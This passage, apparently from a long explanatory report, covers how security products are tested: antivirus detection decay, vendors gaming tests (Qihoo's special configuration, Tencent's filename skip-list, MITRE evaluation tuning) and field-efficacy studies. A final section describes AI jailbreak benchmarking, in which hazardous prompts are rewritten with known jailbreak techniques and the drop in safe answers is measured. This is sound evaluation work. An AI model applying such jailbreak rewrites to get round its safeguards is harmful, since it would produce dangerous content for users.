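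A measured rate of decay therefore depends on both the product and the test set. Someone who wanted a certificate to look durable could test with malware that changes slowly, and an honest tester could do the same by accident.

Retraining helps, as updates do for ordinary antivirus products, but it does not guarantee steady performance. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended edition of the earlier study, reports that some detectors remained inconsistent over time even when researchers kept retraining them.

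### A simple model of decay

A short formula shows how these pieces combine. Let *q* be the share of current attacks that are of a kind the test set does not represent. Let *k* be the product's protection rate against the kinds that the test set does represent, and *n* its protection rate against the rest. An attack is of a represented kind with probability 1 − *q*, and the product then stops it with probability *k*. Otherwise the product stops it with probability *n*. The overall protection rate *R* is the sum of the two:

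*R* = (1 − *q*)*k* + *qn*

This example uses the illustrative values *k* = 0.99 and *n* = 0.55, which are close to the 2010 scores with and without updates. Those scores come from scans alone, so a complete product would probably have a higher *n*.

| Share of attacks not represented (*q*) | Protection rate (*R*) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.858 | 14.2% |
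| 0.5 | 0.77 | 23.0% |

If a tenth of attacks are of a new kind, the protection rate falls by less than five points, but more than five times as many attacks get through. The formula can also be written *R* = *k* − *q*(*k* − *n*), so the loss is the share of new attacks multiplied by the gap between the protection rates for familiar and unfamiliar attacks. A product that handles unfamiliar attacks nearly as well as familiar ones therefore loses little protection, however fast attackers change their methods. Buyers would learn much more about the coming year from a certificate that reported *n* as well as *k*.

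The share *q* can start above zero. In the years when VB100 left out trojans, *q* may have been high on the day a product passed. Measuring *q* requires knowing what attackers are using now, which stale test sets don't show. Chow and colleagues calculate something similar, the share of malware in each later month that belongs to families in the training data. One minus that share is a rough estimate of *q*, though a detector can also miss a new member of a family it was trained on.

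Old attacks also come back, which keeps *q* from rising steadily. Companies that work with Chow and colleagues confirmed that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

The weakest assumption in the model is that *n* stays constant. Attackers drop the new attacks that fail and reuse the ones that work, so the product stops a shrinking share of the new attacks still in use. If *n* fell from 0.55 to 0.30 while *q* was 0.3, the protection rate would be 0.783 instead of 0.858. Updates raise protection, because a vendor that has analysed a new attack can usually stop it about as reliably as an old one. How often a certified product needs retesting depends largely on whether attackers adapt faster than the vendor updates it.

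## How did vendors tune products to the testers, and who controlled the tests?

In the frozen-product tests, the score was accurate when it was measured, and protection fell afterward. A score can also be too high from the start because the vendor prepared the product for the test. Some preparation helps customers, such as fixing a weakness that an earlier test exposed. In *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry*, AMTSO counts finding such faults among the benefits of testing.

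Other preparation does little besides raise the score. The table sorts the common practices by whether customers receive the change and whether it works against attacks outside the test.

| What the vendor does | Do customers get the change? | Does it help outside the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a weakness that a test exposed | Yes | Yes |
| Adds signatures only for the files it missed | Yes | Very little |
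| Flags files because rivals flag them | Yes | Sometimes, but it spreads false alarms |
| Uses stronger settings than the default ones | Only if they change the settings | Yes, often at a cost in speed or false alarms |
| Submits a special build | No | Perhaps, but customers don't have it |
| Skips checks on the tester's own programs | Yes | No, and it can weaken protection |

### Copying other vendors' detections

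Researchers and testers often decide whether a file is malicious by counting how many products flag it, which is how the files in the two Android collections were labeled. If several products wrongly flag a harmless file, it can end up in a test set as malware. A vendor that judged it correctly then loses a point, so it is safer for vendors to copy their rivals' mistake.

An extreme case comes from a reader's comment under Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015). The reader, "drsolly", had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier and remembered a tester who assumed that any file flagged by any product was a virus, so the product with the most false alarms won.

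In 2010, the Russian vendor Kaspersky Lab tested whether other vendors were copying its detections. It made 20 harmless files, set its own product to flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' products. Ten days later, up to 14 other products also flagged the ten files. Kaspersky Lab accepted that loose heuristics might explain some of these detections, but thought copying explained others.

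Copying a rival's verdict can protect customers sooner, because the rival is usually right. But it makes agreement between products weaker evidence that a file is malicious, and testers rely on that agreement.

### Qihoo 360's two configurations

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company that offered free security software, is the best-documented case of a vendor giving testers something different from what its customers ran. Its PC security products had more than 509 million monthly users at the end of 2014, according to *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015).

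The product could use four engines to decide whether a file was malicious. One was Qihoo's own, QVM, and another came from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender.

On 20 April 2015 an anonymous article on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, a Chinese competitor of Qihoo, accused Qihoo of cheating in AV-Comparatives' tests. The writer claimed to be an independent observer. AV-Comparatives began an investigation, which AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin later joined. The three testers compared the versions Qihoo had submitted with those its customers could get, and published their findings at the end of April as *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*.

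| Engine | Versions submitted for testing | Versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | On | Off |
| QVM | Off | On |

Users could change these settings, but most never do, so most tests use a product's default settings. The laboratories said customers' versions would give "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false alarms. Downloading the product from Qihoo's website might not have exposed the difference, because the company had also put the test configuration on pages that looked public.

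Qihoo confirmed that it had adjusted other settings for the tests. It had turned on detection of cracked software and of key generators, which produce licence keys for pirated programs, and had directed cloud look-ups to servers closer to the laboratories. The three laboratories revoked every certificate and ranking they had given Qihoo's products that year.

Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said the extra engine was off by default because most of its users had less powerful computers. According to Computerworld, it called the accusation "without merit" and argued that some popular Chinese add-ons that the laboratories treated as malware were useful. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that the company also announced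 it would leave the tests, saying their standards were outdated and based on how Westerners use the internet.

Some evidence supports the claim that Qihoo had declared the configuration. A participant in the forum thread *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations* (2015) quoted a note, apparently from a test report, that Qihoo's entry used Bitdefender's engine "but no QVM engine". If the quotation is accurate, a laboratory knew which engine it was testing and told its readers, but it may not have known that ordinary customers had the opposite arrangement. The laboratories wrote that Qihoo confirmed this only after several requests. Weak computers could be a good reason to ship the lighter configuration, but in that case the lighter configuration should have been certified.

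It is unclear how much the switch raised Qihoo's scores. The joint statement gave no figures, and the results listed on AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* page are mixed. In December 2014 a Qihoo product labelled "QVM" earned 5.5 of the six points for protection, as many as another Qihoo product without that label, though the label doesn't show whether other engines were also running. In October 2017 AV-TEST tested one Qihoo product in two configurations. It earned one point for protection and no certificate with the default engine, but four points and a certificate with engines from Avira and Bitdefender.

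Both configurations earned 5.5 points for speed in 2017, so the extra engines slowed AV-TEST's machines very little. Those machines may have been faster than the ones Qihoo had in mind.

### Tencent's list of programs to skip

During the investigation, Qihoo accused Baidu and another Chinese company, Tencent, of similar conduct. The laboratories found markers bearing the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, and similar markers in Qihoo's. They found no significant advantage from the markers and accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations. AV-TEST then looked for manipulation of its speed tests and found that Tencent had tuned its product for them.

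Antivirus software slows a computer because it checks programs and files as they are used, so AV-TEST measures how much a product slows ordinary tasks. Tencent's results had improved suspiciously from one month to the next. Andreas Marx, AV-TEST's chief executive, explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that the product recognised the programs in the speed test by their file names and did not scan them. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's product became much slower.

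The list of names also grew each month to include the programs in the next test. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin suggested that Tencent kept the list current through its software, which constantly sent data from users' computers back to the company and made it hard for testers to keep anything secret.

Unlike Qihoo, Tencent had given its customers the same version it gave the testers. All its recent public versions contained the list, so comparing submitted and shipped copies would have revealed no difference. Qihoo's customers lacked an engine that had helped earn the certificate, whereas Tencent's customers had a product that could fail to scan malware that used a name on the list.

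An ordinary protection test was unlikely to find that gap, since most malware writers have no reason to use those names. Tencent's product stopped 99.6% of the threats in a protection test that March, according to Softpedia (2015).

The reader who signed as drsolly blamed the laboratories. He argued that testers should assume vendors are devious, and that renaming the files before each test would take seconds. AV-TEST's own experiment had shown that he was right about renaming. But a weak test does not excuse a vendor that adds a security hole to its product to get a better speed score.

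### What the laboratories changed

The laboratories revoked Tencent's affected awards from 2015 and promised "stricter controls" on participants, but did not describe those controls in the announcement. AMTSO's board supported revoking dishonest vendors' awards and naming the vendors publicly.

Testers can name the engines they tested, as AV-TEST has done in its listings. Its August 2015 entry for Qihoo, about three months after the company had said it would leave the tests, is labelled "BD+QVM", apparently for Bitdefender and QVM. AV-TEST had used such a label at least once before the scandal. Testing the default configuration separately, as AV-TEST did in 2017, gives customers more useful information than a label does.

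Public punishment probably deters some vendors, but only if someone discovers the manipulation. The Qihoo investigation followed an article on a competitor's platform, and Tencent attracted attention because its score rose abruptly. A vendor that raised its score a little each month would have been harder to catch.

### MITRE's open-book test

Vendors can also tune a product without breaking any rule if the tester tells them what to expect. MITRE, an American non-profit, has tested business security products this way since 2019 in its ATT&CK Evaluations. The main series covers endpoint detection and response software, which records activity on an organisation's computers and alerts its security staff to attacks.

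According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE begins a round by choosing real hacking groups and reconstructing their methods from public reports and other intelligence. It then carries out a similar attack on a test network. The results show how each product responded to the steps of the attack. Vendors volunteer to take part, and MITRE does not rank them.

MITRE announces well in advance what kind of attacker a test will cover. In January 2024, it invited vendors to a round on ransomware and North Korean attacks against Apple computers, with results due that December (MITRE, 2024). Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls this "a kind of open-book test" in which vendors can also adjust their products partway through.

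MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, sees a benefit in this. He told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors can improve their products while preparing for the test and again after seeing the results (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025). This helps customers who are worried about a particular hacking group. But a test of announced attacks measures protection against familiar threats (*k* in the earlier model of decay) and is poor evidence of protection against unfamiliar ones (*n*).

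| Year | Participants | Detection results, as Techzine reports them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | Two-thirds of participants below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

These results do not show a trend, because MITRE imitates different attackers each year. Clancy himself warned against comparing one year with another.

### What a claim of 100% can hide

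Because MITRE gives no overall score, vendors calculate their own. In 2023 only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed 100% coverage. According to Techzine, they counted a step as detected even if the product had logged it without raising an alert. An analyst might never look at such a log entry.

In 2024 MITRE added more harmless activity to the test to make it more realistic. Some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts on all kinds of harmless activity. This raised their detection scores, but the same settings would overwhelm a real security team. MITRE's scoring also had faults. Some steps counted only if the product had caught an earlier one, so a vendor could lose credit twice for one missed alert.

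Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised customers not to trust vendors' claims of 100%. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports her view that vendors making such claims have probably quoted only their good results, used unrealistic settings, or treated the exercise as a competition.

Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, uses the term "MITRE Mode" for a version of a product tuned for the test. He alleges that in 2023 many vendors added a leaked copy of MITRE's attack tool to the threats their products recognised, but he names no vendor and gives no evidence. He works for Exabeam, whose software uses data from these products. He proposes that MITRE should test copies of the products bought from a reseller.

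In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported detecting 100% of the attacks. But CrowdStrike's product raised only a handful of alerts in each attack scenario, while Sophos's raised hundreds, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Forrester says Sophos's product may hide some of the minor alerts from users. In a separate exercise with only harmless activity, products from three vendors, including Sophos, blocked some of it.

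### Why vendors left

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its own product work, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it was refocusing its engineers and testers.

Clancy accepted that the test took up a lot of vendors' time. He also thought that MITRE, which tries to make each round harder than the last, might have gone too far in 2025. MITRE had also let its yearly forum lapse, where vendors had helped set the test's objectives. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater", though CrowdStrike took part that year.

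Vendors that expect to do badly have a reason to stay away, and Techzine thinks the departure of weaker products helped raise the 2025 average. MITRE's participant lists show that 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 did not return, and three that had not taken part in 2024 joined. But some of the vendors that left had done well. Palo Alto Networks, for example, claimed to have detected every technique in its last two rounds. A vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from another round and could lose its best advertisement, so a withdrawal alone is weak evidence that a product has got worse.

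Other tests have let vendors withhold their results. In AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Test March 2015* (2015), vendors decided before the test whether to publish their results. Several kept them private, and AV-Comparatives noted that the vendors on the published list were all confident in their products. A reader who saw only that list would overestimate how good such products generally were.

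MITRE has tried to repair its relations with vendors. It planned to revive the forum for 2026 and set up an advisory council in February. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations but did not make clear which series. MITRE published the main results in December in both 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 results do not appear to have come out by the start of December.

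### AMTSO's standard

MITRE's difficulties show how much a voluntary test depends on the companies it examines. Vendors and laboratories had already argued for years, mainly at AMTSO, about how much say those companies should have.

AMTSO adopted a voluntary protocol standard in 2018. A laboratory that follows it must notify vendors before a test and publish a plan explaining how the test will work. Vendors can comment on the plan and on how the laboratory carried it out.

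These rules give vendors influence but no veto, since a laboratory can still test products whose vendors have not become formal participants.

Some vendors' licences barred customers from testing the software, or from publishing the results, without the vendor's permission. Buying a copy anonymously is one of the best ways to avoid testing a version the vendor built specially for the test, but a laboratory that did this under such a licence risked a lawsuit.

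### NSS Labs against the vendors

NSS Labs, an American testing company, fought both the standard and the licence terms in court. CrowdStrike had already sued NSS Labs in February 2017 to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon product. The court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released an unfavourable result.

In September 2018 NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that the vendors had used AMTSO to organise a boycott of laboratories that did not follow the new standard, and had used licence terms to prevent independent tests. By this account, the standard was a way for vendors to control the laboratories that tested their products. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

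NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in May 2019 and retracted its results for Falcon. It acknowledged that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly turned on the product's prevention features. A federal judge dismissed NSS Labs' antitrust complaint in August, and the company withdrew the case in December, so no court examined the evidence for a boycott. NSS Labs closed in 2020.

The retraction is good evidence for the vendors' side, although it came with a legal settlement and so may not have been entirely voluntary. A laboratory that tests a product with its main defence switched off will publish a false result, and the vendor is most likely to notice. According to drsolly, one early antivirus test made a worse mistake by using a collection that contained no viruses. Even MITRE had to drop part of its 2025 round because it could not clearly distinguish an attacker's actions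 from an administrator's legitimate ones.

The argument against vendor influence is that vendors have a much stronger reason to correct errors that lower their scores than errors that raise them. CrowdStrike contested a bad result in court, but a vendor is unlikely to contest an inflated one. If vendors are the only outsiders who review a test, its errors will tend to favour them. Advance notice of a test also gives a vendor time to prepare a special build for it.

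### Correcting a test without knowing the attacks

Much of this conflict is about timing. A vendor can check before a test that its product is working properly, without knowing which attacks the laboratory will use. It can dispute the result afterward, when the laboratory can show it the evidence.

The British laboratory SE Labs has designed a new test, PIVOT, roughly along these lines. According to SE Labs, vendors know when the test period begins and ends but not when the attacks will come. They submit their own configurations, which must resemble a typical customer's. SE Labs publishes its method in advance and shares the results with outside analysts.

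*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet, Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks have joined the program. Palo Alto Networks said when it left MITRE's tests that it still valued independent testing, and its decision to join is consistent with that. The results are due in January 2027, after the analysts have examined them.

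Vendors still have influence under PIVOT. SE Labs ran a private pilot with several of them and collected their feedback, and vendors can take part in the public test only by invitation. They also supply the configuration, so SE Labs needs a way to check that customers use it. Qihoo's declared configuration would have failed that check, but Tencent's product would have passed because its customers had the same list of exceptions as the testers.

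## Do high laboratory scores predict protection on real users' computers?

A laboratory can test the same product customers run and still misjudge how well it protects them, because customers put off updates, borrow USB drives and close warnings without reading them. *Field efficacy* is the share of threats a product stops on real users' computers in ordinary use. It is hard to measure, so laboratories have mostly tried to make their tests more realistic.

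### How a laboratory imitates a user

Each case in AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test begins with a malicious web address that is live at the time. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* sets out the procedure:

1. The testers update every product.
2. Identical computers, each running a different product, open the same address at the same moment.
3. If nothing blocks the malware, it runs. The testers wait several minutes in case the product stops it late or undoes the damage.
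4. Separate monitoring software looks for changes to files, system settings, running programs and network traffic, so the testers don't have to trust the product's own account.
5. The testers return the computers to their original state.

The testers run consumer products with their default settings and full access to their vendors' cloud services. A product passes if it protects the system, whether by blocking the web address, the download or the running program. If it asks the user what to do, the testers always choose "Allow". If that leads to an infection, they count the case as "user-dependent", separately from outright failures.

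The testers also open about a thousand popular websites and install about a hundred popular applications to see whether the product blocks any of them. Too many false alarms lower a product's award.

This imitates real use much better than scanning a folder of files does, but the simulated user is unusually careful. Windows and all other software on the test computers are up to date. Many malicious addresses cannot infect such a computer, and the testers discard them, according to AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026). The test also covers only malware from the internet, so it leaves out infections from USB drives.

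The test may also miss some internet attacks. It uses web addresses that exploit a flaw in the visitor's software or lead straight to a malicious program. *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026), AV-Comparatives' press release about its spring results, describes a worm the laboratory found in files for the 3D-graphics program Maya on a marketplace run by Epic Games. A worm hidden in such a file may not fit either category.

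Another laboratory, PC Security Labs, tried imitating several users instead of one. Its 2013 test had seven profiles, including a gamer, a basic user and an "Internet addict". The products' performance varied with the profile, as Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) report in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*.

### Weighting threats by how common they are

A test that counts every threat equally gives a trojan that reached a million people the same weight as one that reached ten. In 2016 AV-Comparatives used Microsoft's data on how common each threat was to weight its results. A weighted protection rate is a share of encounters instead of a share of threats:

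weighted protection rate = encounters with threats the product stopped / encounters with all threats in the test

Suppose two products each miss four of 400 threats, so both score 99%. If the first product's misses account for one encounter in 10,000 and the second's account for one in 20, their rates weighted by encounters are 99.99% and 95%.

Weighting the score by how often users encounter each threat makes it less precise, because the result then depends on fewer cases. If 40 of the 400 threats account for 90% of encounters, the weighted score is only about as precise as an unweighted score from 49 cases.

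Weights based on Microsoft's data could also favour Microsoft's own antivirus product. Microsoft collects data from far more computers than any laboratory does, but its software can count only the threats it recognises, so a threat it overlooked would get too little weight.

### Two cases out of 400

AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products on 400 cases from February to May 2026. A MalwareTips forum discussion, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), quotes the results for two of them. Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of the threats, missing four, and raised no false alarms. ESET's product blocked 98.5%, missing six, and raised two false alarms.

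The top scores were even closer in a test of business products from March to June. According to J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic all scored 99.8% on 400 cases, which works out to one miss each.

The difference between Defender and ESET could easily be luck. Both products faced the same addresses, so only the cases where one succeeded and the other failed can separate them. There may have been just two, both in Defender's favour. If the products were equally good, two such cases would favour the same product half the time. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference between two products tested on the same cases must be at least six misses, which is 1.5 points in a test of this size.

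More cases would help, but they take time to collect. Suppose two products really stop 99% and 98.5% of threats. Even if the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses, a laboratory needs about 1,600 cases for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. At AV-Comparatives' current 100 cases a month, that would take 16 months, and by then the products and the malware would have changed.

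AV-Comparatives allows for this by grouping products with similar scores into clusters and treating all products in a cluster as equally effective, provided their false alarms are below the industry average. But products with similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. According to a participant in the MalwareTips discussion, Microsoft Defender was in the first cluster and ESET in the second. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft, but not ESET, among the seven vendors that earned the top award, a difference that may have resulted from two cases.

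A new rule lowers the published scores slightly. Since the start of 2026, the testers have run somewhat more than 100 cases a month, then removed the oldest cases that every product stopped until 100 were left. A product's misses stay the same but become a larger share of the total. The web edition of AV-Comparatives' factsheet *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) lists 212 cases in one place and 200 in others. If 212 was the number before the cut, the score of a product with four misses fell from 98.1% to 98.0%.

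The choice of test cases also helps explain why scores are so high. AV-Comparatives says that almost all major products handle the exploits in circulation well, and warns that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread malware in that test. In the earlier model's terms, these scores measure *k*, protection against familiar kinds of attack, much better than *n*, protection against the rest.

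When protection rates are this close, buyers can often learn more by comparing false alarms. In the September 2025 Malware Protection Test, Panda and Bitdefender gave nearly equal protection, but Panda raised about twelve times as many false alarms.

### Fifty laptops in Montréal

In 2009 Anil Somayaji and colleagues proposed testing security software the way doctors test drugs, by giving it to people and recording what happens during everyday use. Researchers at École Polytechnique de Montréal and Carleton University ran the first such trial in the winter of 2011–12.

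The researchers recruited 50 people through posters and newspaper advertisements on the Université de Montréal campus, and nearly two-thirds were students. Each participant bought an identical Windows 7 laptop at a reduced price, with Trend Micro antivirus software already installed. The researchers hoped that people would behave normally on a laptop they owned. Participants brought the laptop in for inspection once a month for four months, and those who attended every session got the full price back and a little more.

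The trial tested only Trend Micro's software and had no control group, so it could not compare the software with another product or with no protection.

The software detected 380 suspicious files on 19 laptops, or 95 after removing repeats on the same laptop. To find threats the software had missed, the researchers listed each laptop's browser add-ons, running programs and programs that started automatically. They looked these up in online databases, investigated anything unfamiliar, and found 20 missed threats on ten laptops.

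Most were browser toolbars and add-ons that changed the home page, redirected searches or showed advertisements. The worst was a fake antivirus program that shut down every application except the browser and prompted the user for payment details. The user phoned the researchers, but the program was gone by the time they inspected the laptop.

Field efficacy is the number of threats detected divided by the number detected or missed:

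95 / (95 + 20) = 82.6%

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues round this to 83%. If only the missed adware (software that shows unwanted advertising) and fake antivirus program count as failures, the result is 95 of 103, or 92%, and they use this higher figure in their conclusion. For comparison, they cite scores of 98% from AV-Comparatives and 99% from PC Security Labs, which they describe as results for the same product and period. They suggest that antivirus software may be like a vaccine, which often protects people less well in ordinary life than in clinical tests.

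### What counts as a missed threat?

With so few threats, chance could move the result by several points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 75% to 89% for 95 of 115, and about 85% to 96% for 95 of 103. Both intervals are below the laboratory scores.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume that the threats were independent, which they weren't. One laptop accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. If the software missed nothing on that laptop, excluding it would lower the result to 67 of 87, or 77%.

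The definition of a threat matters even more. *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012), the first report on the trial, sorted the 20 misses differently.

| Classification | 2012 report | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 |
| Unwanted software | 7 | 12 |
| Adware | 9 | 7 |
| Possible malware | 1 | 0 |
| Definite malware | 1 | 1 (the fake antivirus program) |

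Two files that the group called clean in 2012 apparently counted as threats by 2018. The result depends heavily on which of these categories count.

| Misses counted | Number | Field efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 82.6% |
| Adware and definite or possible malware (2012 classification) | 11 | 89.6% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus program (2018 classification) | 8 | 92.2% |
| Definite or possible malware only (2012 classification) | 2 | 97.9% |

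Under the strictest definition, the gap between field and laboratory results disappears. A broader definition is also reasonable, because the participants had not knowingly installed the toolbars and might well have wanted their antivirus software to stop them. But a fair comparison needs the same definition in the field and the laboratory, and laboratories tend to leave out doubtful cases. AV-Comparatives, for example, removes "grey" files and websites from its real-world test.

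Months after the trial, the researchers scanned 19 of the 20 missed files with the same Trend Micro software, and it still flagged none of them. If the company had simply been slow to add detection, it would probably have done so by then. The company may have decided that these programs were not malware.

### Was the comparison with the laboratories fair?

The laboratory scores were a poor match for the trial in other ways. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite two reports from 2013, the year after the trial ended. AV-Comparatives' report covered a file-scanning test, while PC Security Labs ran its test on Windows 8, which Microsoft released after the trial. The product on the laptops is also unclear. The 2012 report names Titanium Maximum Security, which Trend Micro sold to home users, while the 2018 paper names OfficeScan 8.0, a business product.

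The researchers also counted successes differently from a laboratory that tests protection. All 95 detections came from file scans, so they seem to leave out threats that the product's web filter blocked before a file arrived. A real-world laboratory test would have counted those as successes, so 83% may be too low.

But some of the detections may not count as full successes. The software quarantined 78 of the 95 files and failed to quarantine ten. If those ten count as failures, field efficacy falls to 74%, although the files did not necessarily do any harm. The researchers also acknowledge that their inspections may have missed some malware and that some of the 95 detections may have been false alarms.

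Trend Micro helped fund the trial and supplied the licences. Bias in favour of the product seems unlikely, since a sponsor would hardly have wanted a result of 83%. But the wider message that laboratory tests do not reflect real use suited Trend Micro, which had made a similar complaint when it left VB100 in 2008.

In 2012 the researchers wrote that their results were not statistically significant, and presented the trial mainly as proof that the method was workable. The trial is fairly good evidence that antivirus products let unwanted software onto people's computers, but weak evidence that the product tested stopped less real malware than laboratory tests would have predicted.

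### Different users, different threats

The trial gives stronger evidence of how much people's exposure varies. Of the 50 participants, 27 had no known threats in four months, while the other 23 averaged five each. At a protection rate of 98%, someone who meets five threats still has about a 10% chance that at least one will get through.

Of the 14 people who used file-sharing networks, 12 (86%) encountered at least one threat, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31%). File-sharers were about 2.8 times as likely to encounter one. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe them as 13.64 times more likely to experience an attack, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

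The participants also behaved differently from the user AV-Comparatives simulates. At least 17 of the 95 detected threats arrived on USB sticks or external drives, which the Real-World Protection Test leaves out. The average laptop had seven out-of-date applications, although the trial found no clear link between these and attacks. The testers take more risk in one respect, because they always choose "Allow", whereas about 60% or more of the participants said each month that they read the software's warnings and followed its advice.

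Participants could not easily judge their own protection. When the researchers asked about threats that the software had missed, eight users said they had noticed something strange and seven said they had not. Users whose software had missed a threat rated their protection at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a customer whose certified product is failing may not know that the certificate is out of date.

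### Microsoft's data on millions of computers

The Montréal trial cost $23,250, and the researchers proposed a larger one with 200 people and four products for about $50,000. Each product would again have had 50 users, who would have encountered perhaps 115 threats in total. At protection rates around 90%, differences between products of less than about eight percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. Distinguishing a product that stops 98% of threats from one that stops 99% would take about 2,300 threats per product, or roughly a thousand users per product for four months.

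Microsoft already collects data on that scale. Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues used it to compare antivirus products in *Are They Real? Real-Life Comparative Tests of Anti-Virus Products* (2016). Their data came from Microsoft's antivirus program, Windows Defender, and its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checks Windows computers for common malware. The 2016 summary puts the number of machines in the billions, and the 2018 paper puts it in the millions. The researchers observed computers with whatever protection their owners had chosen, rather than assigning products to users.

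They found that the products ranked differently for different groups of users. Performance varied significantly with age group, gender and socio-economic status. In the 2018 paper, it also varied with the type of malware and users' surroundings.

One likely reason is that different users encounter different threats. The 2018 paper describes a related study of three million devices, which found that men, especially young men, encountered more malware overall, while women were slightly more likely to encounter adware. Older users were more susceptible to ransomware and fake security programs.

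This could reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that product A stops 99% of trojans and 80% of adware, while product B stops 96% of trojans and 95% of adware.

| Users' threats | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% trojans, 5% adware | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% trojans, 50% adware | 89.5% | 95.5% |

A is better for the people in the first row and B for those in the second, even though the products are the same in both rows. Weighting a laboratory test by worldwide prevalence would not solve this, because the weights would be wrong for many users.

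Infection rates on real computers can mislead because people choose their own antivirus software, and one product's users may encounter more threats than another's. Suppose product A's users encounter ten threats a year and it stops 98% of them, while product B's users encounter three and it stops 95%. A's users will average 0.2 infections a year and B's only 0.15, although A is the better product. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, but not for every difference in behaviour. Microsoft's tools also count only the infections they detect, and Microsoft competes with the other vendors. One of the study's four researchers worked there, and another had left shortly before.

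Self-selection can badly distort field results. In 2009 the security company SurfRight reported on 107,435 people who had used its scanner over 55 days. It found infections on 32% of the computers with antivirus protection and 46% of those without. Many people probably ran the scanner because they already suspected an infection, so the protected computers in the sample were disproportionately those where protection had failed. The figures therefore don't establish that antivirus software prevented less than a third of infections, as a direct comparison would suggest.

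A laboratory could make its scores more useful by publishing a separate protection rate for each kind of threat. A school or business could then weight those rates by how often its own users face each kind. This would take many more test cases than laboratories use now, because if a product misses four of 400, that is too few misses to estimate a rate for each kind of threat.

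## Do AI safeguards that pass fixed tests hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the antivirus tests described so far run the same malware against every product, and many tests of AI safeguards work the same way. In a *fixed test*, the testers choose the attacks before they see the product and do not change them in response to it. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker watches how a particular safeguard responds and revises the attack accordingly. Some testers instead measure how much expert time or money it takes to break a safeguard, which is useful because almost every safeguard breaks eventually.

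The testing method can determine the result. In the summer of 2026, one group of testers failed to find a general-purpose jailbreak for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, while another group had found at least one in every round of its testing.

### Known attacks on 39 models

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate chatbot benchmark, has built a jailbreak benchmark on top of it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how version 0.5 works:

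1. The testers give a model 1,200 hazardous prompts in plain form. Another AI model, the judge, marks each answer safe or unsafe.
2. Software rewrites every prompt with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak techniques.
3. The testers give the model the rewritten prompts, and the same judge marks the answers.
4. The testers subtract the second share of safe answers from the first. Goel and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap.

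The test covered 39 open-weight text models, which anyone can download and run. Under attack, their average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model did worse, and 35 of the 39 fell at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. The drop was smallest for sexual content (6 points) and largest for hate (26 points). In a smaller trial of five models that also accept images, the average share of safe answers fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, though one model did better under attack.

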